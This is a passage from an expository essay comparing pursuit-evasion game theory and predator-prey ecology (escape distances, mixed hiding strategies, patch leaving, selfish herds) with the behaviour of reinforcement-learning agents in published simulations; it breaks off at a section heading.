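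Even a pedestrian who can dodge forever from some starting positions cannot escape from others, such as just in front of the bumper. Isaacs used the term "barrier" for the boundary between positions where the pursuer can force a capture and positions where the evader can escape. No amount of training can save an evader that starts on the wrong side of the barrier, so an experiment's capture rate, averaged over random starts, depends partly on how many of those starts were already lost.

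Researchers can compute barriers for slightly harder games. In the game of two cars, where both players have a minimum turning circle, *HJ-Gauss* (2026) numerically computes a barrier that agrees with the standard solution, which goes back to work by Merz in 1972. The calculation involved no learning, but researchers could use the barrier to test a trained evader by starting it at points on either side and counting its escapes. Weintraub and colleagues describe a NASA report that made a similar comparison with human players, using a differential game to measure how a manually piloted vehicle differed from an optimally controlled one.

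Some learned evasion does look like the pedestrian's. In *Min-Max Q-Learning for Multi-Player Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020), an evader heading for a target starts with pursuers on all four sides and learns a swerve-like manoeuvre. Methods that fixed the payoffs in advance instead of learning them didn't produce it.

The stops and sharp turns of the 2026 flying evader make sense against a fast pursuer that can't turn well, but its feints are harder to explain as optimal play. Alpern and Lee (2018) note in *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* that pursuit games usually give both players perfect information and have solutions in pure strategies, meaning there is a definite best move in each position. An optimal pursuer in such a game would ignore a feint. Feints work against a pursuer that reacts late or predicts badly, which suggests that the evader learned a best response to one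 opponent's weaknesses, not an equilibrium strategy.

### The lion and the man

Isaacs's examples give one player more speed and the other more agility. In an older puzzle, a lion and a man, both treated as points, move around a circular arena with the same top speed, and both can turn instantly. Abram Besicovitch showed in the 1950s that the man can evade the lion forever, even though the lion seems certain to win eventually.

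Let the arena have radius 1 and both players speed 1. For a short time t, the man runs at right angles to the line joining him to the lion, choosing the side on which the centre lies. If the lion was at distance d, the man ends up √(d² + t²) from where it stood. That is more than t, so the lion can't have reached him. Since he ran at right angles to the direction of the centre or partly towards it, the square of his distance from the centre has grown by at most t². He then makes another run based on the lion's new position.

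Suppose the nth run has length 0.6/n, so the runs measure 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and so on. Their squares add up to about 0.59. If the man starts halfway out, at a squared distance of 0.25 from the centre, his squared distance never exceeds about 0.84. He therefore stays within about 0.92 of the centre and never meets the wall. But the lengths of the runs add up without limit, so the escape never ends, although the lion may come closer and closer.

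The lion wins a turn-based version in which the man goes first and each player moves up to one step per turn. The lion walks to the centre, then uses each full step to get as far out as it can on the line between the centre and the man. When the man runs sideways, the lion has a shorter distance to cover to stay in line because it is nearer the centre, so it uses the rest of its step to move outwards. The man can't double back past the lion without coming within one step of it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the lion therefore either catches the man or increases the square of its distance from the centre by at least 1 on every turn. In an arena with a radius of 10 steps, it wins within about 100 turns of reaching the centre.

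In continuous time, the man escapes by reacting after ever shorter intervals. When the players take turns, he can react only once per turn, and the lion sees each of his steps before replying. Simulated games differ from both versions because they run in fixed time steps, often with both sides moving at once, and a pursuer catches an evader by touching its body rather than by landing on the same point. These details, which a designer may have chosen for convenience, can decide whether a perfect evader would get away. Simple Tag also ends after 25 steps, which is too few for a strategy as slow as the lion's to work.

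### When the pursuer can't see

In all of these games the players can see each other. When their sight is limited, following a fixed plan becomes a disadvantage. Weintraub and colleagues quote Isaacs as writing that limiting what each player knows "appears to be the most vital area for future research".

*Being hunted how randomness can help* (Lidbetter, 2015) describes two fugitives in the television series *Hunted* who lasted only a few days because a hunter spotted a pattern in their behaviour and predicted which bus route they would take. The remedy is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with carefully set probabilities. Even an opponent who knows the probabilities can't predict the choice.

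Isaacs posed the classic version, the princess and monster game. A monster searches a dark room for a princess, who can move as she likes, and both know the room's shape. The monster wants to find her quickly, and she wants to delay being found. Shmuel Gal solved this game in the late 1970s for rooms that are large compared with the monster's reach. The princess should go to a random spot, stay still for a while, and then repeat this with a new spot chosen independently of the last. If she moves too often, she may run into the monster, and if she stays too long, the monster's search will reach her.

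A much smaller game shows the same preference for keeping still. *Social Distancing, Gathering, Search Games* analyses two searchers and a hider who move between three places arranged in a ring. A player's "laziness" determines how often it stays put. At the saddle point the hider's laziness is about 0.51 and the searchers' is about 0.28, so the searchers move more often.

### Three hiding places

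Mixed strategies are easiest to see in a game small enough to solve by hand. A hider picks open ground, long grass or a thicket, and a seeker then checks one of the three. If the seeker checks the right place, it finds the hider with probability 1 on open ground, 1/2 in long grass and 1/4 in the thicket. If it checks the wrong place, the hider wins.

A seeker who knows that the hider always uses the thicket, which looks like the obvious choice, will always look there and find the hider 1/4 of the time.

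Suppose the hider chooses open ground, grass and thicket with probabilities a, b and c. A seeker who checks the open ground succeeds with probability a, one who checks the grass with probability b/2, and one who checks the thicket with probability c/4. An informed seeker will check the place where its chance of success is highest, so the hider minimizes that chance by making all three equal. If each is v, then a = v, b = 2v and c = 4v. The hider's probabilities sum to 1, so 7v = 1 and v = 1/7. The hider should therefore use the open ground 1/7 of the time, the grass 2/7 and the thicket 4/7, and the seeker then finds it 1/7 of the time wherever it looks.

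No other mixture is safer. If all three success rates were below 1/7, then a would be below 1/7, b below 2/7 and c below 4/7, so their sum would be less than 1.

The seeker's best mixture has the same proportions. If the seeker checks the three places with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, its chance of finding the hider is 1/7 wherever the hider is (1/7 × 1, 2/7 × 1/2 or 4/7 × 1/4). Neither side can improve by changing alone, so the pair is an equilibrium and the value of the game is 1/7. The table gives the seeker's chance of finding the hider for three hiding plans.

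| Hider's plan | Seeker checks all places equally often | Seeker plays 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | Seeker knows the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the thicket | 1/12 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| All places equally often | 7/36 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The table implies that a hider trained against a fixed seeker that checks all places equally often should settle on the thicket, where the risk is only 1/12. Only a seeker that adapts gives the hider a reason to spread out. Even then, every plan does equally well against the equilibrium seeker, so the hider has no incentive to prefer the equilibrium mixture. A trained policy can represent that mixture, but if a researcher tested it by always taking its most probable action, the hider would choose the thicket every time.

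Shmuel Gal and Jérôme Casas introduced the general model in *Succession of hide-seek and pursuit-evasion at heterogeneous locations* (2014). There the probabilities describe whether a predator that has found the prey also wins the chase that follows, but the arithmetic is the same. As Alpern and Lee restate the result, the predator checks k places and captures the prey with probability

min( k ÷ (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ), smallest p ).

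With one look in the example, this gives 1/7. With two looks, the formula gives 1/4, which is smaller than 2/7, so the hider should go to the thicket every time. Hiding at random helps only while the predator is likely to look in the wrong places.

In *Prey should hide more randomly when a predator attacks more persistently*, Gal, Alpern and Casas (2015) model a predator that can search again after a failed chase. They find that random hiding is better for the prey when repeated pursuit is likely.

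Alpern and Lee add search times, which can lead to surprising solutions. In their example, four places take 5, 3, 4 and 7 units of time to search, with capture probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.4, and the predator has 7 units in total. The prey should hide in them with probabilities 12/23, 0, 8/23 and 3/23. It never hides where the capture probability is 0.2, but sometimes hides where it is 0.4, because searching there takes all the predator's time.

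A hider trained in a game like this could be given a precise numerical test, but Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek doesn't provide one. Hiders in a locked fort have almost no chance of being seen, so they have no reason to randomise until the seekers learn to get in. The best-known example of learned hiding therefore doesn't test game theory's most distinctive prediction about hiding, which is that hiders should randomise.

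### One trained evader, five teams of pursuers

Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, trained an evader and three pursuers together in an empty, bounded particle world for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps. They then froze the evader and tested it against four teams that followed fixed formulas. A "Chaser" heads for the evader's current position at full speed. An "Interceptor" heads for the nearest point where it would meet the evader if the evader kept its speed and direction. Each team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

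| Pursuers | Total collisions with the evader |
|---|---|
| 3 Chasers | 144 |
| 2 Chasers, 1 Interceptor | 907 |
| 1 Chaser, 2 Interceptors | 1,109 |
| 3 Interceptors | 1,377 |
| The 3 pursuers trained with the evader | 99,700 |

The results agree with the equilibrium guarantee, since no unfamiliar team did better than the evader's training partners. But they hardly test whether the evader plays well, because a poor evader could produce the same table if its training partners had learned to exploit it. A simple team scoring more than 99,700 would have shown that the trained pursuers were not a best response to this evader. Testing the evader would mean trying other evaders against the trained pursuers, but Sharma and colleagues used the same evader throughout.

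The evader ran in circles against all four formula-driven teams, at an average distance of 0.5 to 0.55 from the centre in an arena that extends from −1 to +1. Its average distance was 0.75 to 0.85 against its training partners. Circling defeats Chasers because a slower pursuer that always heads straight for a target moving around a circle ends up on a smaller circle inside it and never catches up. If the evader circles at 0.5 and a Chaser is 80% as fast, the Chaser settles at 0.4 from the centre, always 0.3 behind. Extra Chasers add little because they end up in the same trailing position. Interceptors cut the corner and do better, but they aim at a point on a straight path that the evader keeps leaving.

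So circling is a sensible reply to Chasers, and it resembles optimal play. Sharma and colleagues didn't solve their game, so we don't know how close the evader came to optimal play. They suggest that the learned policy contains several strategies for different opponents, because a classifier could identify which team the evader was facing from the evader's positions alone, with up to 98.66% accuracy. But a single rule could produce the same result, because a policy that reacts to the pursuers' positions will trace different paths when the pursuers move differently.

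### A grid where the evader nearly always loses

In *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games within a bounded 2D grid*, Xu and Dang (2025) trained both the pursuers and the evader, and the pursuers caught the evader in 99.9% of 1,000 randomised trials. Xu and Dang define six basic pursuit actions (flank, engage, ambush, drive, chase and intercept), which two pursuers can combine in 21 ways. They group the recorded paths by similarity to find recurring patterns. In "lazy pursuit", one pursuer makes little effort while its movements complement the other's. In other patterns, the pursuers drive the evader into a corner in steps or pin it against an edge.

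A capture rate this high is a poor measure of the evader's skill. Mathematicians have solved a similar turn-based game, cops and robbers, in which all players see each other and move one cell at a time along rows or columns. On a grid at least two cells wide and two cells high, a single pursuer can't force a capture, because whenever it moves next to the evader, the evader has another neighbouring cell that the pursuer can't reach on its next move. Two pursuers always win if they play perfectly, even against a perfect evader, so only the time until capture would reflect the evader's skill. Whether this is also true of a particular game used to train agents depends on the players' speeds and the order of moves.

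Driving the evader towards corners also resembles a method from differential games, in which several pursuers cooperate to shrink the region closer to the evader than to any of them. But Xu and Dang found their patterns by sorting paths into groups, which describes what the agents did without showing that it was optimal. Most of the patterns they named are also behaviours of the pursuers, not the evader.

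### A game in which looking gives the pursuer away

*Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a theoretical prediction. The pursuer can't see the evader, but it can query the evader's position at any step. Each query reveals both players' positions to each other, and the evader then automatically shoots. The shot hits with probability 2^(−r/rₑ), where r is the distance between the players and rₑ is a "shooting radius", so the risk is one half at that radius and a quarter at twice that distance. Between queries, each player knows only its own position and what it remembers of the other.

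In an earlier and simpler version of the game, Huang and Zhu had proved that the pursuer should query at regular intervals. That version is zero-sum, gives the pursuer favourable conditions such as better manoeuvrability, and has no shooting. La Gatta and colleagues dropped these assumptions and compared regular querying with a learned policy over 500 test episodes:

| Pursuer's querying | Wins | Shot | Runs out of time |
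|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
| Every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| Learned | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

The learned policy was irregular. In the example games, the pursuer usually searched near its starting point first, circled where it expected the evader to be, and sometimes sent several queries close together to corner it. The policy beat the best regular schedule by only 4.4 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant. The comparison fairly tests whether the old solution carries over to a harsher game, and shows that it does so only roughly. This doesn't contradict Huang and Zhu's theorem, because the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. It also doesn't show that the learned policy is an equilibrium, since La Gatta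 and colleagues know of no formula for their game's equilibrium.

The evader's speed ranged from a tenth of the pursuer's to four times the pursuer's, but the speed ratio had no significant effect on how often the pursuer won, which seems to contradict Isaacs. The equations of motion may explain this. They give both players the same maximum sideways acceleration, so the radius of a player's tightest turn grows with the square of its speed. Like the chauffeur, a fast evader therefore turns poorly. At four times the pursuer's speed, it needs a circle 16 times as wide, and it has to turn inside a bounded arena without knowing where the pursuer is between queries.

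La Gatta and colleagues also varied whether each side had a module for predicting the other's position between sightings. When neither side had one, the pursuer won 47.2% of games. When only the evader had one, the pursuer won 17%, and the evader survived until time ran out in 44.6%. The module gives the evader no new information, because it uses only the last sighting and the time since then, which the policy already receives. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value, so two such different results couldn't both come from equilibrium play. The rewards in this game are not exactly opposed, so this isn't a proof, but the evaders without the module probably played much worse than they could have with the information they had.

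## Ecology: when prey flee, hide or keep feeding

In most pursuit games, an evader only has to evade. Real prey also have to eat and breed, and running or hiding leaves them less time for both. Ecologists therefore treat fleeing and hiding as trade-offs, in which an animal should accept some danger when avoiding it would mean losing too much food or too many chances to breed. If trained agents face similar trade-offs, the same theories should predict when they run, how long they hide and when they abandon food.

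### When to run

Prey often notice a predator well before they flee from it. In 1986, the biologists Ron Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill proposed an explanation, now called optimal escape theory. Staying put becomes more dangerous as the predator approaches, but fleeing uses energy and means leaving food behind. The animal should run at the distance where the danger of staying begins to outweigh these losses, which ecologists call the flight initiation distance.

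Suppose that staying while a predator is d metres away is as bad for an animal as losing 12/d units of food. An animal that would lose 2 units by fleeing should run when the predator is 6 metres away. If it is feeding somewhere richer and would lose 4 units, it should wait until the predator is 3 metres away.

The evader in Simple Tag has no food to lose and no penalty for moving, so it has no reason to let a pursuer approach. Prey in Simple World Comm earn points for food, which gives them a reason to keep feeding as a predator approaches. Nobody seems to have published a test of flight distance in trained agents, although it would be easy to vary how rich the food is and record how close the predator gets before the agent leaves.

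An animal could flee at the distance the theory predicts without weighing the danger of staying against what it would lose by leaving. Javůrková, Šizling and colleagues (2012), in *An Alternative Theoretical Approach to Escape Decision-Making*, propose that a nesting duck takes off when the visible area of a predator's image grows by more than a set amount between two looks. That area is proportional to (1 − c)/d², where c is the fraction of the predator that vegetation hides and d is the distance to the predator. If the predator walks straight towards the nest, the growth per small step is proportional to (1 − c)/d³. Hiding half of the predator should therefore shorten the flight distance by about a fifth, since the cube root of ½ is 0.79.

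To test the idea, an observer walked towards 17 mallard nests at half a metre per second, either directly or along a line that passed one metre from the nest. On average, the ducks fled when the observer was 2.4 metres away on a direct approach and 1.9 metres away on a passing one. Flight distances were shorter in denser vegetation only when the observer approached directly, as the model predicts. The sample is small, and a well-hidden duck may also stay longer because it is safer. Javůrková and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible, because evolution could favour a simple visual rule that usually gives a good trade-off. A trained agent could likewise flee at a nearly optimal distance by reacting to a single number in its observation.

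### How long to stay hidden

Prey in a refuge, where the predator cannot see or reach them, must decide when to come out. If the predator leaves regardless of what the prey does, this is the same kind of trade-off as before. The danger outside falls with time while the harm from missed meals grows, so hungry prey should come out sooner.

The problem is harder when the predator may be waiting outside and the prey can't check. Ecologists call this the waiting game. In a simple version with invented numbers, the prey comes out early or late, and the predator leaves at once or waits for a while:

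| | Predator leaves at once | Predator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Prey comes out early | prey 0, predator 0 | prey −20, predator +7 |
| Prey comes out late | prey −4, predator 0 | prey −4, predator −3 |

If the predator always left, the prey would come out early, and the predator would then do better to wait. But if the predator always waited, the prey would come out late, and the predator would do better to leave. At equilibrium, both choose at random. The predator waits 1/5 of the time, so the prey loses 20 × 1/5 = 4 on average by coming out early, the same as by coming out late. The prey comes out early 3/10 of the time, so the predator gains 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0 on average by waiting, the same as by leaving.

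If the prey is hungrier and loses 8 by coming out late, the predator should wait twice as often. The prey's own probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the predator's payoffs. Hunger should therefore bring prey out sooner when the predator's behaviour is fixed, but not at equilibrium against a predator that adapts. Researchers could test this by training hungry and well-fed agents against both kinds of predator, though they don't appear to have done so.

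One simulation combines hunger with a refuge. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent with an energy reserve lives in a small grid world with food in one corner and an area that the predator can't enter. The agent's objective is to keep a wide range of future actions and states open, and death would end them all. It gets no reward for hiding or fleeing, yet it lures the predator around an obstacle to reach the food. The paper reports the optimal policy at different energy levels, which shows how to use the refuge well in this world, but it doesn't show whether an agent would learn that policy by trial and error.

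### Unpredictable flight

Many animals turn erratically when a predator chases them. Biologists call this protean behaviour, after Proteus, a Greek god who kept changing shape to escape capture. A predator that can predict its prey's path can take a shorter route to intercept it, and erratic turns remove that advantage. But turning also slows the prey's escape, so it should help mainly when the predator is close or good at predicting.

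The closest thing to protean flight in trained agents is the drone chase in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. In one recorded chase, at speeds of up to about 7.5 metres per second, the evader lasted 13 seconds. But the pursuer had learned to anticipate its manoeuvres, which suggests that at least some were predictable. A sharp turn that looks erratic to a human can still be the same response every time a pursuer approaches from a particular angle.

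A proper test would measure how accurately an observer could predict the evader's next turn. Low accuracy would not by itself show that unpredictability is a defence, because many training methods reward agents for varied actions to encourage exploration, so some of the randomness could come from the algorithm. If unpredictability is a defence, evaders trained against pursuers that predict paths should be harder to predict than those trained against pursuers that only follow.

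### Feeding in the open

Ecologists use the term "landscape of fear" for the way danger, as prey perceive it, varies from place to place. They can't ask an animal how dangerous a place seems, but they can measure how much food it leaves there. In 1988, the ecologist Joel Brown gave the rule behind this method. An animal should leave a patch of food when

H = C + P + MOC,

where H is the rate at which it is harvesting food, C is the metabolic cost of feeding there, P is the cost of predation risk, and MOC is the missed opportunity cost, or the value of what it could be doing elsewhere. As food runs out, H falls until it no longer covers the three costs.

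Suppose a patch under cover and a patch in the open each start with 200 units of food, and an animal harvests 10% of what remains per minute. P, expressed in food, is the chance of death per minute times the value of staying alive, here 5,000 units. If the chance is 1 in 5,000 under cover and 1 in 1,000 in the open, P is 1 unit per minute under cover and 5 in the open.

| | Covered patch | Open patch |
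|---|---|---|
| Metabolic cost (C) | 2 | 2 |
| Predation cost (P) | 1 | 5 |
| Missed opportunities (MOC) | 1 | 1 |
| Harvest rate at which to leave | 4 | 8 |
| Food left behind | 40 | 80 |
| Time spent feeding | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |

An ecologist could calculate the difference in P between the two patches from the leftover food alone. The extra 40 units in the open patch correspond to a difference of 4 in the harvest rate, which equals the difference in P. Hunger changes the result by making food more valuable relative to safety. If P halves and the other costs stay the same, the animal should leave 35 units under cover and 55 in the open.

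In a game, the designer sets the penalty for being caught relative to the reward for food. In Simple World Comm, the penalty equals the reward for two and a half meals, and the prey keeps playing after it is caught. If the penalty were ten times as large, the same algorithm should learn to take fewer risks. An agent that followed Brown's rule would show that it had learned the trade-off in its reward, which needn't resemble the one animals face.

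Researchers seem to have checked only one prediction in this group, patch leaving, against an exact figure in trained agents, and they did so without predators. If P is zero and feeding uses no more energy than travelling, Brown's rule reduces to the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. Under this theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its harvest rate there falls to the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

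In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a flat world with two patches. An agent's reward fell by about 1% with each step it spent in a patch, and entering one patch refilled the other. The agents stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between patches, as the theorem predicts, but they left an average of 15.8 steps too late. Many animals also stay too long. In the agents, discounting could explain the delay, because it makes a small reward now look better than a larger one after a journey. When the researchers included discounting in the calculation, the average error fell to 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero, although the standard error of 2.8 steps means the true average could be about six steps higher or lower.

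Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a similar test in two dimensions. They calculated that the optimal stay in a patch rises from 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart to 40 when they are 9 apart. The DreamerV2 agent, which learns to predict what will happen next and trains partly on simulated experience, stayed for close to the optimal time. An agent trained with PPO, which learns no such model, stayed much too long at every distance. Its average stay was longest when the patches were closest together, which is when the optimal stay is shortest.

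Fonseca and colleagues conclude that anticipation, more than reward maximisation alone, produces efficient patch leaving. That seems too strong, because they didn't tune any of the algorithms and they compared the agents with the undiscounted theorem. Wispinski and colleagues trained agents that had no predictive model either, and these came close to the optimum once the calculation included discounting.

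Brown's predation term still needs this kind of test, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues have analysed 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit in a world with predators.

### Cover, sight and planning

The best place to hide depends on where the predator will go next, so prey might benefit from planning ahead. Mugan and MacIver studied when planning helps in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020). Their simulated prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey, and it chased the prey 75% of the time and moved at random the rest.

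One of the two types of prey in this study used an explicit planner, a tree-search algorithm that simulated possible moves by both animals and picked a move with good expected results. Neither type was a trained neural network. Mugan and MacIver gave the planner a map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. It planned again after each real move. It could simulate between 1 and 5,000 states, but even 5,000 let it look only about six moves ahead, and safety was at least 14 moves away.

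The other type acted from habit. It chose from a library of complete paths that had worked for the best planner, preferring those that had earned more reward when it used them. It then followed the chosen path to the end, whatever the predator did.

The first experiment represented open water with a grid that had no obstacles, where the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Survival rose with visual range for prey that simulated 1,000 or 5,000 states, but not significantly for those that simulated 100. Prey that acted on habit did about as well as the best planners at every range, because the successful paths mostly followed the edge of the grid and planning could improve little on them.

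The second experiment simulated a land habitat. Prey could see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. The researchers made 20 random maps at each of ten levels of clutter, measured by entropy, which is 0 for an empty grid and 1 when obstacles fill half of it.

| Clutter | Entropy | Cells filled by obstacles | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–0.3 | up to about 5% | no significant difference between planning and habit |
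| Middling | 0.4–0.6 | about 8–15% | highest for planners, significantly lower for habit |
| High | 0.7–0.9 | about 19–32% | no significant difference between planning and habit |

With a moderate amount of cover, planners moved back and forth behind obstacles to stay out of view, and sometimes lured the predator one way before going another. But when Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's view to five cells or fewer on such maps, planners survived significantly less often, at about the same rate as habit-based prey with long sight. Hybrid prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas survived about as often as prey that always planned.

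The comparison with habit overstates the benefit of looking ahead, because some of the planners' lead could come simply from responding to the predator. Habit-based prey ignored the predator once they had set off, whereas even a simple trained policy can respond to it at every step. Comparisons among planners are better evidence for planning, since simulating more states helped most at middling levels of cover. Researchers would have to put trained agents on the same maps to find out whether they need to plan.

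### Mice and trained agents in the same maze

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compares mice and trained agents on the same task in a hexagonal arena with obstacles. Eight thirsty mice crossed the arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. In a simulated copy, agents earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for getting caught. The main agent, TDMPC-2, learned a model of its environment and used it to plan.

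| | Mice | TDMPC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Runs that mostly followed walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs that began with waiting | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average number of steps | 14.04 | 7.09 |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |

Mice and agents had similar success rates but behaved very differently. Mice paused near the entrance and behind obstacles, while agents headed straight for the goal. Han and colleagues describe the agents as lacking an instinct for self-preservation, and suggest this is partly because standard reinforcement learning does not include mortality.

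A simpler explanation is the reward. If every run ended in +1 or −1, the mice would average 0.72 before discounting and the agents 0.60. But the mice took twice as long, so with a discount factor below about 0.974, the agents' quick, risky route would earn more.

The researchers then multiplied the penalties by 200. Agents followed walls more and explored more widely, much as Brown's rule would suggest when P rises, but they still didn't wait. They began to wait after the researchers also lowered the value of situations where some actions looked much better than others, as they typically did when the predator was near. Agents trained with both changes waited in 32.4% of runs and took 13.89 steps on average. The researchers designed these changes to make agents behave like mice, so the match shows how an agent could become cautious, but not why mice are. Mice avoided the robot after a single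 puff of air, whereas the agents needed several.

### Populations that eat, breed and die

In most games, prey have no metabolism, live for a fixed number of steps, and only lose points when caught. Park, Lee and colleagues added births and deaths in *Co-Evolution of Predator-Prey Ecosystems by Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They put 100 predators and 500 prey on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where each animal saw only the 5-by-5 square around it. Predators starved after 15 steps without food and sometimes reproduced when they ate. Prey sometimes reproduced when they moved into an empty cell, and died at age 30. All predators shared one learned policy and all prey shared another.

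The two populations rose and fell in cycles, much as in the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard mathematical model of predators and prey. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply. They then eat so many prey that their own numbers fall, which lets the prey recover.

The cycles alone are not evidence of learning, because the rules for birth and death produced them even when agents moved at random. With random movement, the populations were smaller and swung more widely, which put them at risk of extinction. When Park and colleagues switched from random to trained policies after 500 steps, both populations grew and the swings shrank, which reduced that risk.

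These animals had lifetimes, but lifespan played little part in their learning. A predator earned +1 for a capture, and a prey animal lost 1 when captured "as a result of its action". Neither earned anything for living longer or having offspring. Read literally, the prey's rule penalizes moving into a predator but not failing to flee from one.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, went further and let the reward itself evolve. Their prey and predators spend energy, eat, age, reproduce and die. Each newborn starts with a random network and has to learn everything by PPO. It inherits only four numbers, or weights, with small mutations, and these define its reward at each step:

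w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × effort + 0.1 × w₃ × closeness of the nearest prey + 0.1 × w₄ × closeness of the nearest predator.

A negative w₄ makes the sight of a predator unpleasant, which the researchers interpret as fear. Selection acts on it only indirectly, because animals whose weights lead them to learn useful behaviour leave more descendants. Each run covers nearly 500 generations of prey.

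In three of five runs, most prey came to fear predators. In the other two, most were attracted to predators (a positive w₄), but they were also strongly drawn to other prey, which may have protected them instead. Fear was stronger when predators had wider mouths, which made prey easier to catch. In the runs with the most food, most prey were attracted to predators, though only 5 of 13 such runs avoided extinction.

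In a separate experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that drained 10 units of energy from any animal that fell in. In all five runs that avoided extinction, the animals evolved to like the sight of pits, apparently because uneaten food collected around them. Unlike predators, the pits didn't move or multiply, and a well-fed animal could survive falling in. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most.

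This work partly answers the objection that a designer decides what simulated prey want, because evolution determined whether prey felt fear and how strongly. But Kanagawa and Doya still chose the four things a reward could depend on, and their arena had no cover, so prey could not evolve a liking for hiding places.

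## Ecology: why prey learn to flock

Where there is no cover, as in Kanagawa and Doya's arena, an animal may only be able to hide behind other animals. Trained agents also form groups in open arenas, and much of the debate is about whether the group protects its members or forms simply because they all flee the same way.

### The selfish herd

In 1971, the biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined frogs sitting around the edge of a circular pond. A snake surfaces at random and eats the nearest frog. Each frog's "domain of danger" is the stretch of edge that is closer to it than to any other frog, which reaches halfway to the neighbour on each side.

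Suppose a frog has a gap of 14 units on its left and 6 on its right. Its domain of danger is 7 + 3 = 10. If it jumps into a gap of 4 between two other frogs, its domain shrinks to 2, wherever in the gap it lands. On an edge 100 units long, its risk falls from 10% to 2%.

The jump raises the other frogs' combined risk. The old neighbours now have a gap of 20 between them, which adds 3 to one domain and 7 to the other, while the new neighbours' domains shrink by 2 in total. The domains still add up to the whole edge, and the snake still eats one frog. Every frog has the same reason to jump, so they bunch together into what Hamilton called a selfish herd, even though this saves no lives overall.

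On open ground, an animal's domain of danger is the area closer to it than to any other animal. *Estimating individual exposure to predation risk in group-living baboons, Papio anubis* points out a flaw in this definition, which gives animals at the edge of a group an infinite domain. Some researchers therefore limit the distance from which a predator can attack.

Evidence from real animals partly supports Hamilton. *Aerial attack strategies of hawks hunting bats* reports that hawks attacked lone bats disproportionately often, although they still made more attacks on bats in the column. In *Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk and survival*, predators were more likely to target fish with larger domains of danger, but also fish near the centre of the school, where Hamilton's theory predicts safety. The theory also explains crowding better than it explains why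 animals move in the same direction.

### The confusion effect

A group can also make a predator less successful. The predator may struggle to follow one target among many similar moving ones. Biologists call this the confusion effect. Unlike the selfish herd, it can reduce the total number of deaths.

*Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (Olson, Hintze and colleagues, 2012) cites a review that found apparent confusion in 16 of 25 predator-prey systems. In the paper's simulation, an attack succeeds with probability 1/A, where A is the number of prey the predator can see within 30 units of its target, including the target. An attack on one of four prey standing together therefore succeeds a quarter of the time. If the predator picks its target at random, each of the four has a 1/16 chance of dying in that attack, compared with 1/4 without confusion. A group may still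 attract more attacks than a lone animal, which would reduce the benefit.

### SELFish: flocking from a survival reward

In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) tested whether prey would learn to exploit a distractible predator. Their system, SELFish, puts ten prey and one predator in a square 40 units wide that wraps around at the edges, so an animal that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The square has no obstacles, and prey can pass through each other.

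Prey receive +1 for each step they survive and −1,000 for being caught, with no reward for staying close to others. They move at a constant speed and choose only how sharply to turn. Each one observes the distance, direction and heading of the predator and its nearest neighbours (five neighbours with one learning algorithm, one with the other). Only one agent learns at a time, and after each episode the researchers copy its network to the other nine.

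The predator follows a fixed script. If several prey are within a certain distance, it picks one at random and follows it for a while before choosing again. Otherwise, it heads for the nearest one. It usually moves as fast as the prey but sometimes sprints, because at equal speed the prey could run away forever.

The prey learned to form flocks. Hahn and colleagues compared these with Boids, a program that Craig Reynolds published in 1987 to imitate flocking birds. Each boid turns towards its neighbours' average heading, moves towards their average position and avoids crowding them. The researchers added a force pushing boids away from the predator and adjusted the strength of each rule to improve survival. In tests with 40 prey, the learned flocks resembled the rule-based ones in number, size and spacing, but the trained agents were less well aligned than the boids and tended to quiver.

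Under a third policy, TurnAway, prey ignored one another and turned directly away from the predator. Many more of them ended up outside any group, yet they survived longer than the trained prey, both individually and as a population. The trained agents had therefore learned to flock when a simpler rule would have earned them more reward.

Prey fleeing the same predator may move together without responding to each other. To rule this out, Hahn and colleagues fixed the predator in place. The trained prey still gathered as far from it as possible and circled around one another, which the researchers took as evidence of genuine flocking. But in a square whose edges wrap around, only one point is farthest from a fixed predator, half the square's width away both horizontally and vertically. Prey that stayed as far from the predator as possible would all end up near that point, even if they ignored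 each other.

### How much the predator builds in

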